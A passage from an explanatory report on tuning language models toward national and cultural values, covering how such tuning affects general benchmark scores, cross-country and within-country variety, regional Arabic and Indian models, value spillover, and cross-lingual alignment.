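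People also noticed the difference. Evaluators from India, Japan and Brazil read pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the tuned model's response 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The evaluators saw dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would probably be harder to notice in everyday use.

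After tuning, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 63.17 to 63.67, as did the score on a short version of the exam. But the team ran this check only on the Brazilian adapter. Brazil was the one country of the three where evaluators saw no clear change, so its adapter is a weak test of whether a large change in values reduces general ability. The study also had no American adapter for comparison, although the dataset includes the United States.

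### Five country models that resemble one another

The five adapters moved closer to their target countries but stayed similar to each other. *PLURAL* compared the countries' GLOBE profiles in pairs and found an average difference of 0.494 points per dimension. The same average for the five adapters was 0.089.

*share of difference kept = 0.089 / 0.494 ≈ 18%*

If Indians and Brazilians differed by one point on some dimension, models that kept 18% of that difference would be 0.18 points apart.

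All five models also appear to have moved in largely the same direction, with a much smaller adjustment for each country. The Indian model's error fell by 0.361, so its scores must have moved by at least that much on average, which is four times the average difference between two of the finished models. The shared movement may be a shift away from Western values or just a change in how the model gives advice.

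An experiment without survey answers supports this reading. The team wrote preference pairs from short descriptions of fictional people connected with India. Training on about 5,000 of these pairs cut the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for 5,000 pairs that used real survey answers. The survey answers clearly helped, but the model moved somewhat closer to India's profile without them.

The training data contained differences between countries. A simple program identified a person's country, out of five, 89.4% of the time from the survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the compression therefore happened when the model learned from the pairs.

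The training method affected how much of the difference the models kept. With SFT on the preferred replies instead of DPO, they kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. Disagreement within countries may also matter. In the factory example, a Brazilian who approves of unofficial strikes would produce the opposite preference, and one adapter has to learn from both people.

Compression makes the MMLU result harder to interpret. If most of what the Brazilian adapter learned was common to all five countries, its score is weak evidence of how much learning Brazilian values in particular reduces performance.

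### Variety lost within a country

A model can also match a country's typical answer without reproducing the disagreement among its people. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this with World Values Survey data from twelve countries. The models received a description of about 60 words of a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answers. They were trained on 15 questions and tested on six others.

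The study compares the spread of predicted answers with the spread of real ones:

*spread kept = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers*

The table shows how much of the spread in people's survey answers a 70-billion-parameter Llama model keeps as it goes through the training stages of Tulu 3, an open assistant, and then DPO on survey answers. For example, if Nigerians' answers to a question have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the model's have one of 0.22, the model has kept 11% of the spread. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

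| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread kept, Western countries | Spread kept, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After survey tuning | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model exaggerated disagreement by about the same amount everywhere. Ordinary SFT then reduced the spread of answers far more outside the West. Ordinary alignment therefore had an uneven effect, as claim A predicts, but the model lost variety of opinion rather than exam performance. The unevenness also depends on the model, and it was small at every stage in the smaller Qwen 3.5.

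Survey tuning made the Llama model's predictions more accurate but its answers more uniform. The tuned model's answers had only 11% of the spread of real answers in Nigeria and 16% in Ethiopia. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Real respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44 on this question, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

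Training for accuracy can reasonably cause some compression. Two people with the same 60-word description often disagree, and the best single guess for both is a typical answer. Ziaei estimated that an ideal guesser with only these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The tuned model kept roughly twice as much as that ideal in Western countries. In Nigeria it kept only about a third as much as the ideal, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have revealed.

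The gain in accuracy is also less impressive when compared with two simple baselines. Always choosing a question's most common answer overall would be right 52.6% of the time, and choosing its most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time. Survey tuning moved the model from below the first figure to halfway between them.

Making the model choose its words more randomly did not restore the variety. Replacing one prediction in twenty with one from an untuned model raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a subset of the test data, but the spread for Nigeria reached only 0.36. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which tuned two models on World Values Survey answers with supervised fine-tuning, also found a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity.

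This could matter more than a point or two on MMLU to a government that wants a model to represent its citizens. It is a failure of distributional pluralism, the idea that a model's answers should vary as the population's do. But Ziaei's experiment doesn't test claim B, because it used one model trained on all twelve countries together and included no general exam.

### An absent tax or a small change in values

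The experiments differ in how they trained the models, how they measured the change in values, and whether they had a suitable control.

| Study | Training | Change in values or cultural tasks | General ability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SFT on about 550 short answers | 8.1% better on cultural tasks | No loss on most benchmarks | US model |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | SFT, six passes | No direct measure | MMLU down 2.6 points on average (instruction-tuned Llama) | US adapter |
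| *PLURAL* | DPO on about 18,000 pairs, one pass | Error down 15.7 to 27.7% | MMLU up 0.5 points, Brazil only | None |
| Ziaei | DPO on 100,000 pairs, twelve countries together | 8.2 points more accurate | No exam | None |

The MMLU results in the second and third rows are for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its starting score was 63.17 in the PLURAL study and 45.38 in the study by Adilazuarda and colleagues. The PLURAL team used standard testing software. Adilazuarda and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, gave the model only 25 tokens for its answer and reported F1 instead of the percentage correct. Their test seems to have missed a good deal of the model's knowledge, so a change of 2.6 points could reflect how well the model expressed its answers as much as any gain or loss of knowledge.

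The training could explain the rest of the difference. Survey answers are often a single number, and training on a small set of them six times could disrupt how a model normally answers. PLURAL's replies read like ordinary chatbot answers, and the team trained on them once, at a quarter of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. DPO also compares the model with its starting version, which discourages large changes. These choices should reduce forgetting, but they may also limit how much the model's values change.

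Another kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tuned three models to give less weight to one value at a time, such as achievement or security. After SFT on survey ratings, the models' ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale, while ratings for other values changed much less. The control model was trained on the same prompts with its original ratings, so any difference between the two came from the change in values.

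The researchers then asked the models to judge personal disputes that people had posted on Reddit. On a weighted measure of how far the judgments shifted in the expected direction, the three models scored 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 after SFT, and 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3 after DPO. If DPO is also the weaker method for national values, its use in PLURAL could help explain both the compression and the absence of a tax. The comparison is loose, because the DPO pairs in this study were short statements for and against a value, not full replies to someone asking for advice.

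SFT does not necessarily cause a large loss, either. Nie and colleagues tested the SFT models on MMLU and GSM8K and found no catastrophic drop, even though the survey ratings had changed a lot. The models could still have lost a few points, which is the size of effect that matters for claim B.

Conformity was the exception. The models rated it lower after training, but their judgments of the Reddit disputes did not shift in the expected direction. Most of the training statements about conformity described following rules or showing restraint. When the team rewrote them as things a person actively does, the average shift became positive in all three models. A survey-tuned model could therefore give the intended answers about obedience or tradition without changing its advice, and such a model might well have no alignment tax because its behaviour has barely changed.

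*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* gives the clearest sign that larger shifts in a model's values reduce its accuracy more. This 2026 study steered three models towards the values of four countries and tested them on 1,000 questions from Global MMLU. Gemma, which was the easiest to steer, fell from 60.8% to 53.0%. Qwen fell from 73.4% to 70.4%, and Llama's score changed relatively little. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the published averages combine all four countries, so they can't show whether steering towards some countries' values lowers accuracy more than steering towards others.

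A controlled test could use the PLURAL data to compare American, Brazilian and Zimbabwean adapters that SFT had moved equally far towards their targets. Several runs per country would show how much scores vary by chance. The two US results from Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest this variation could be several points.

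## Models built for a country or region

A government or company that wants a local model usually takes an open general model and trains it on a large amount of text in the local language, which developers call continued pretraining. Then it runs its own SFT, and sometimes preference tuning, with local examples. It seldom trains the model on survey answers alone. This process changes the model's language, its instructions and perhaps its values, and any of these changes could lower English scores.

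### Scores before and after adaptation

Four projects have published scores for both the original model and the adapted one. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes Arabic models from Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents two Hindi models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and its partners. *Sarvam-M*, a technical post by Sarvam AI, covers a model for ten Indian languages. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of the four, Gnani.AI's Indian-language version of Nvidia's Nemotron.

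| Model and starting point | Stages | Work on local values | English score | Local-language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 13B, from Llama 2 13B | New vocabulary, 1.2 trillion tokens of text, SFT, DPO | Preference data partly about Middle Eastern culture and religion | MMLU 53.3 → 61.8 | ArabicMMLU 35.8 → 68.1 |
| Nanda-10B, from Llama 3 8B | New vocabulary and layers, 65 billion Hindi tokens plus English, SFT | Safety examples about Hindi-speaking regions | Average of several exams 58.3 → 58.0 | Hindi MMLU 38.5 → 43.0 |
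| Sarvam-M, from Mistral Small 24B | SFT, reinforcement learning | About 5% of prompts given new answers suited to India | MMLU 88 → 87 | MILU, Indian languages 59 → 75 |
| Gnani.AI's model, from Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | New vocabulary, 1.17 trillion tokens of text | None at this stage | MMLU 78.5 → 75.1 | MILU 40.6 → 53.5 |

The developers measured all these scores themselves. Local-language scores rose by 4.5 to 32 points, while changes in the English scores ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 8.5.

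ALLaM's English gain may have come from changes other than learning Arabic. More than half of the new training text was English, including a lot of computer code, and Bari and colleagues replaced Meta's SFT data with millions of their own examples. An English-only model trained on the same amount of text might have gained more. They also found that smaller models got worse at HellaSwag, the English common-sense test, when Arabic was added to the training text, while the 70-billion-parameter model improved in both languages.

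Nanda-10B's average English exam score fell by only 0.3 points, but it did much worse on open-ended English questions. GPT-4o compared its answers to 80 of these questions with those of Meta's finished Llama 3 assistant. Nanda-10B won 3 comparisons, tied 24 and lost 53. In Hindi it won 63 and lost 10. The larger Nanda-87B won 2 English comparisons and lost 67. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that English performance was not compromised. Hindi training is probably not the only cause of the loss, because Nanda's developers started from Meta's base models and had to do all the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) themselves, and their SFT differed from Meta's.

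Nanda-87B also did worse on an exam in the language it was built for, scoring 50.1% on Hindi MMLU compared with 63.9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant. The instruction data may be the cause. In the part that Singh, Banerjee and colleagues list, about 2.6 million of 2.8 million examples are transliteration exercises, which convert words between Hindi and Roman script. They left cross-language exercises out of Nanda-10B's training because these lowered its performance.

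Sarvam-M's scores come from a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. This reasoning could account for part of its gain in Indian languages and could also hide some loss of knowledge in English.

AceGPT is another Arabic model built from Llama 2. Its training included reinforcement learning with a reward model designed to take account of Arabic culture, according to *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025). Bari and colleagues, who did not develop AceGPT, tested its 7-billion-parameter chat version. It scored 44.5% on English MMLU, 1.9 points below Llama 2 Chat, and 45.8% on ArabicMMLU, 12.5 points above Llama 2 Chat.

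*ArabicMMLU* (2024), the paper that introduced that exam, also tested AceGPT before and after its SFT and reinforcement learning, and the score rose from 33.9% to 46.9%. When the researchers changed the language of the prompt and of the answer letters, the base model fell to 26.9%, slightly below chance, while the chat model stayed at 47.0%. So part of the gain came from learning to handle the exam's format. Together, the two stages had a negative tax in Arabic, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the culture-aware rewards and how much from the SFT before them.

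### Protecting English during language training

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep training on English. Bari and colleagues tried six mixtures of Arabic and English in short runs and chose one with 55% English. The full run used 660 billion English tokens and 540 billion Arabic ones, so training on English used more than half of this stage's computing power. The Nanda models used equal amounts of English and Hindi.

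The ALLaM team had too little Arabic text to fill the Arabic share of the model's training data, so they machine-translated half of that share from English. In their tests, the translations also reduced the loss of English ability, perhaps by helping the model connect the two languages. But a translated American web page still has American content, so a method that protects English ability may do little for local values.

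A training mixture that works best for one language can be a poor one for another. Benki and colleagues did a trial run on 120 billion tokens, 45% of them in Indian languages. MILU scores rose by 14.4 points in Kannada and 12.4 in Tamil, but Hindi, the strongest Indian language at the start, fell by 1.8 points, about as much as English. Raising the Indian-language share to 60% did not improve the overall result.

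Llama 3's tokenizer split Hindi text into 2.61 tokens per word. The Nanda team expanded the vocabulary with about 25,600 Hindi tokens, which lowered the figure to 1.19, so training on Hindi text and generating it take less compute. The original tokens keep their places, so English text is split exactly as before, at 1.35 tokens per word.

The model represents each token with a row of numbers. Benki and colleagues set each new token's row to the average of the rows for the tokens it replaced, because random numbers would be a poor starting point. If a Tamil word used to take three tokens, its new token starts as the average of those three. The team then trained only the new rows on about 3 billion tokens before training the rest of the model. Adding 32,000 tokens made the model about 0.5% larger.

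The old rows were supposed to stay fixed during this step, but at first they did not. The training software applied weight decay, a routine that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

*new weight = old weight − η · λ · old weight*

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If η · λ is five millionths, 8,000 steps shrink a weight by about 4%, which is roughly the drift the team measured. English scores fell almost to chance, although the training error looked normal. Saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards fixed the problem.

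A low learning rate also helps limit the loss of English performance. Benki and colleagues compared four rates and found that the highest gave the best predictions on a validation set of mostly Indian-language text, but a rate ten times lower best preserved English scores. Even at the lower rate, the finished model lost 9.4 points on MMLU-Pro.

For stronger protection, the Nanda team froze the original layers during continued pretraining and added one new layer after every four to learn Hindi. This made the models about a quarter larger, so every answer takes about a quarter more computing power, in English as well as Hindi. The model's behaviour can still change, because the new layers also affect its output and supervised fine-tuning follows. The poor results in written English show the limits of this protection.

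Merging weights takes much less computation, since it needs only storage space and a short calculation, with no further training. Sarvam AI combined copies of its model saved after the first and second passes through the training data, and the result matched or beat both on nearly every benchmark. However, both copies had already been adapted to Indian languages, and the merge did not include the original Mistral. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, reduced the alignment tax by averaging weights from before and after training. To make up for weaker factual knowledge, Sarvam AI also tested letting the model look things up in a knowledge base, which improved its short factual answers but made it slightly slower.

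None of these projects ran the full training with and without each protection, so their final scores can't show how much each one helped. The total computing time is easier to state. Gnani.AI's continued pretraining took about 35,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Bari and colleagues estimate 5 million GPU-hours on older A100 chips for the whole ALLaM project, which trained several models, one of them from scratch.

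### Language and values in ALLaM's training

ALLaM's developers published enough intermediate scores to separate some of the effects. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's scores at successive training stages. ACVA is a test about Arabic culture and values.

| Stage | ArabicMMLU | ACVA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35.8 | 64.5 |
| After continued pretraining | 51.5 | 77.8 |
| After SFT | 68.5 | 76.7 |
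| After DPO | 68.1 | 78.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement on ACVA came from training on the raw text, before any alignment. This is consistent with ACVA being a test that a model can pass by knowing facts about Arab societies, whatever values it expresses when giving advice.

DPO was the stage that dealt most directly with values. Its 25,854 human-checked examples covered Middle Eastern culture, religion and ethical dilemmas, as well as human rights, illegal activities and the model's personality. During this stage, the ACVA score rose by 1.9 points, ArabicMMLU fell by 0.4, and English MMLU fell from 63.3 to 61.8. If the SFT model in this comparison was the starting point for DPO, the stage's alignment tax was 1.5 points on English MMLU.

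That is the closest any of these reports comes to measuring the loss from tuning to local values, but it is a poor measure. The same data also trained the model to be safer and less terse, and Bari and colleagues did not train a second copy on American examples for comparison. Exam scores also leave out refusals. In the study of Middle Eastern survey questions, ALLaM's refusals rose more on sensitive topics than any other model's.

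The other projects provide less evidence about how cultural tuning affects performance. Gnani.AI's losses come from a language-training stage that included no work on values. The Nanda report doesn't compare scores with and without its safety examples about Hindi-speaking regions. Sarvam AI made its cultural changes within the SFT data, so their effect can't be separated from that of the language training.

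Some of those changes removed values that came from elsewhere. Sarvam AI used other companies' models to write its training answers, and one answer to a question about American elections explained the Chinese government's principle of non-interference. The company flagged about 0.5% of its examples for political or cultural bias and replaced the answers. It then rewrote the answers to about 5% of the prompts, on subjects such as daily life, customs and education, to suit an Indian context.

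### Testing Indian models for Indian values

MBZUAI itself warns in *Building an AI model that actually speaks Hindi* (2026) that "fluency is not the same as cultural fit". *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested the cultural fit of six Indian models, including Sarvam-M and Nanda-10B, and six general ones.

One test used ten World Values Survey questions that place each country on a map with two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. With ordinary English prompts, every model built for India was farther from India on this map than the United States was.

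A second test used 94 questions from Pew surveys on which Indian and American opinion differ. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them:

*lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)*

A model's lean is its similarity to Indian opinion minus its similarity to American opinion, divided by one minus the two countries' similarity to each other. A lean of 1 would be fully Indian and −1 fully American. The paper calculates the lean question by question and reports −0.22 for Sarvam-M, whose average similarity was 0.44 to Indian opinion and 0.55 to American opinion. The two countries' average similarity to each other was 0.48. Krutrim-2 and Nanda-10B also leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three Indian models were close to neutral. Asking in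 Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

Four of the Indian models can be compared with the general models they came from. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers to questions about Indian culture and about Indian etiquette.

| Original → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian culture | Indian etiquette |
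|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |

All four models moved closer to Indian opinion, which the paper's headline findings leave out, but they also moved closer to American opinion. A likely reason is that their answers became less extreme, since a model that spreads its probabilities widely will partly match almost any population.

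One survey question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Among Indians, 30% said very good and 17% very bad, while 63% of Americans said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so its similarity to Indian opinion on this question is about 0.23 (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gave all five options the same probability would score about 0.86. Rising similarity to Indian opinion can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as learning. Uncertainty may explain the results for Airavata and Gajendra, whose etiquette scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing.

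The knowledge tests are small. The test on Indian culture had 46 questions, so Sarvam-M's two-point drop amounts to about one question, although the researchers asked each one 120 times and consider the drop statistically significant. Sarvam-M's 26-point drop on 29 etiquette questions is harder to dismiss. In one of these questions, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral Small correctly called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it.

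A writing experiment gave similar results. Indian participants wrote short essays, some unaided and others with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For a participant writing about India's Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made every first suggestion Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic.

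Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of local text, since developers translated much of the instruction data for these models from English. Gnani.AI's results suggest that this shortage is only part of the problem. The company trained its model on over a trillion tokens, a large share of them in Indian languages, and the model gained 12.9 points on MILU. But its score on Sanskriti, a test of knowledge about Indian culture, fell by 3.3 points, almost exactly as much as its MMLU score.

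The study is stronger evidence about language training than about value training. Most of the six models had little or no training aimed at Indian values, and Sarvam-M's cultural rewriting covered only a small part of its data. By contrast, the survey-trained adapters in *PLURAL* moved Llama towards India's profile. The six models are also fairly small and no longer new. On its *Sarvam-M (Reasoning LLM)* page, Sarvam AI tells users to switch to the much larger Sarvam-105B, whose values may differ.

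### A small loss when the values stay the same

Sarvam-M's MMLU score fell by one point, but this doesn't show how adopting Indian values affects a model's performance, because Sarvam-M did not adopt them. Its opinions leaned towards the United States at least as much as Mistral Small's did. The loss resulted from learning Indian languages, training in reasoning and everything else the company changed.

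A large loss can mislead in the same way. Gnani.AI's model lost 9.4 points on MMLU-Pro before anyone had tried to change its values, so the loss did not come from making those values more Indian and is not evidence for claim B. It still matters to a company choosing a model, whatever caused it.

Regional models could still provide a good test, because their most expensive training stage needs to happen only once. A team could copy one model that had finished its Hindi training and run the controlled comparison for claim B on the copies, using Indian and American preference pairs written in Hindi. ALLaM's preference data had about 26,000 checked examples, and tuning on sets of that size would cost little compared with training on a trillion tokens of text.

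## Trade-offs among values, safety and local knowledge

Tuning a model on Indian preference pairs could make it worse for some of its users in ways that a general exam like MMLU would not detect. Training it to respect elders might also change its answers about personal freedom, or the model might start answering questions about daily life in India the way an American would.

### Values that move together

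Jiajun Chen and Hua Shen's *Value Alignment Tax* measures how training or prompting a model towards one value shifts its others. It uses a standard psychology list of 56 values, such as social order and enjoying life, sorted into ten groups, such as security and hedonism.

GPT-4o mini wrote 264 scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of the 56 values, it wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The paper calls these 29,568 actions "scenarios" and describes them as validated across nine countries, but people checked only 54 of them. They gave the scenes an average of 3.24 out of 5 for cultural grounding.

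Each test model rates the actions from 1 to 5, once before and once after the change. The ratings give every group of values a score from −1 to 1.

*gain = target value's average score after − its average score before*

The tax depends on whether two values, such as tradition and security, shift in the same situations. The correlation between their shifts, r, is close to 1 if tradition rises most where security rises most, and close to −1 if tradition falls most there.

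*tax on one value = √(sum of its r² with every other value)*

*system-wide tax = √(average of the squared taxes on all the values)*

In a hypothetical model with three values, shifts in security correlate at 0.6 with shifts in tradition and at −0.3 with shifts in hedonism, while shifts in tradition and hedonism are uncorrelated. The tax on security is √(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.67. The tax is 0.6 on tradition and 0.3 on hedonism, so the system-wide tax is √((0.45 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3) = 0.55.

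Squaring removes the sign, so a welcome shift counts the same as an unwelcome one. The formula would also give a tax of zero if a value such as tradition shifted by the same amount in every scene, because a uniform shift doesn't correlate with anything. Chen and Shen cover that case with a separate measure, which divides the average shift in another value by the gain on the target.

They first steered four models by putting two, four or eight example decisions in the prompt. When they steered against power, GPT-4o mini had a gain of 0.12 and a system-wide tax of 0.14, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gain of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09. That is one of the widest differences in tax between models with similar gains.

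These taxes are small. In the main results, the system-wide tax ranges from 0.09 to 0.15, which with ten values corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05. Much of the tax may be random variation in the models' ratings, because it barely depended on how far the target value moved. On hedonism, one set of prompts gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a gain of 0.83 with a tax of 0.13, and another gave GPT-4o mini a gain of 0.02 with a tax of 0.14.

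Chen and Shen also trained a small Qwen3 model with SFT and with DPO. The table gives averages over several saved versions, except for SFT on hedonism, which has only one.

| Target value | Gain, DPO | Tax, DPO | Gain, SFT | Tax, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Power | 0.093 | 0.135 | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Security | −0.148 | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.101 |
| Stimulation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.110 |

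The paper concludes that DPO achieves similar gains with a higher tax. The averages give limited support for this conclusion. DPO had the higher tax on power and security, but SFT didn't move power in the intended direction, and both methods moved security in the wrong direction. On hedonism, where both methods worked about equally well, the taxes were the same.

Individual answers show more clearly what a side effect might look like. In one scenario, volunteers help families at a crowded health fair. Before it was steered against power, the model offered to guide families to services and watch their children. Afterwards, it chose to wait quietly and let them manage on their own. Steering against a desire for control apparently made the model less helpful too, but Chen and Shen picked this example because the change was large.

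Conformity, tradition and security most often shifted along with other values. People in different countries disagree a good deal about tradition, so these shifts could matter for pluralism. But the study pooled the data from its 12 countries, so it can't show whether the side effects were worse for Nigerian or Pakistani values than for American ones.

### Separating one value from another

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used a measure that is easier to interpret. They steered a small Llama model's answers to climate questions towards one of four concerns: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. To do this, they added a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. AI judges then decided whether the steered or the ordinary answer emphasised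 each concern more.

*net effect = % of wins on the target concern − average % of wins on the other three*

A win rate of 50% means no change. Ordinary steering won 55.2% of comparisons on the target and 49.4% on the others, a net effect of about 6 points.

The directions for different concerns overlap, so pushing a model towards one also pushes it partly towards another. If the directions for economics and social justice overlap by 0.7, a push of 1 towards economics also pushes the model 0.7 towards social justice. Pushing 1.96 towards economics and 1.37 away from social justice corrects for this. The total push towards economics is then 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and the total towards social justice is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0.

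The correction raised the net effect to about 14 points. Wins on the target rose only to 56.8%, while wins on the other concerns fell to 42.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answers that emphasized the other concerns less than the unsteered model did. That suits an economist who wants only cost-benefit analysis, but not someone who also cares about social justice. Pan and colleagues let users request several concerns at once and weight each one, so users can deliberately adjust related values together.

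### Training on different groups' ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Dalia Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people from different groups, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training.

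In Ali and colleagues' study, people who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black than for White participants. Ali and colleagues describe these odds ratios as differences in the ratings themselves, such as "18% less toxic". Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

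They then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o mini scored the results, rating toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings.
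- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

The second result may not show a larger loss for a non-dominant group. Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so they may have had a different idea of what it involves. A model trained on their ratings could get lower scores from GPT-4o mini even if it was better by their standard. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show that Black users in general would agree. Having each group judge the models would have been a better test.

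The choice of group changed one quality without significantly changing the other. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness. At least for these two qualities, there was little of the spillover that Chen and Shen describe.

Technical choices mattered more than the choice of group. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity, compared with no training.

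| How the team used the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, every rating kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

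Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.203 more than keeping only unanimous ones, nearly six times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Some of this gap is probably due to the amount of data, since raters fully agreed on few answers. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging the ratings worked much better than using one person's, even though both leave a single rating per answer.

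The training method made a large difference too. The team trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, using either DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. DPO on toxicity alone lowered it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller. Emotional awareness was about the same whether the team trained for lower toxicity or for emotional awareness.

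Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support this for one kind of inclusiveness, keeping the views of people who disagree with the majority. They are weaker evidence about non-dominant cultures, because both countries in the study are rich and Western. The team did not test the models' general ability.

### English-centred answers to local questions

A model that answers a factual question correctly in English may fail to do so in Greek. Researchers try to fix this by making the model process the same content similarly in every language, which they call cross-lingual alignment. "Alignment" here refers to languages rather than values, though some of the methods are forms of SFT and preference tuning.

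*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) examines how such alignment affects questions whose answers should differ across languages. For example, a model might answer "What is the emergency number?" with 911 in every language.

They tested four methods on the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- SFT on about 6,000 English prompts and answers, translated into the six languages.
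- Preference tuning on the same data, which teaches the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question.
- Matched representations, which combines SFT with training that makes the model's middle layers respond alike to a sentence and its translation.
- Steering towards English, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity and involves no training.

Global MMLU measured shared knowledge, and BLEnD, a test about everyday life in different countries, measured local knowledge. The country's name was removed from each BLEnD question, so a model had to infer from Greek text that a question was about Greece. The table shows average percentages of correct answers.

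| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Steering towards English | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| SFT | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Preference tuning | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Matched representations | 61.2 | 45.0 |

Every method raised scores on Global MMLU and lowered scores on local questions. Preference tuning gained 1.9 points on Global MMLU but lost 3.4 on local questions, so measuring the tax with Global MMLU alone would make it look negative.

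The model also came to favour English-centred answers. About 40% of the BLEnD questions had an answer associated with the United States or Britain among their four options, and with all three training methods the model picked that option more often as training went on. The training data may have contributed, since its answers were translated from English.

The losses on BLEnD differed a lot between languages.

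| Language and country | Score before | Change, preference tuning | Change, matched representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, China | 58.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 47.8 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Korean, South Korea | 52.2 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Spanish, Spain | 39.9 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Greek, Greece | 48.5 | −3.7 | −6.1 |
| Arabic, Algeria | 38.9 | −7.2 | −4.5 |

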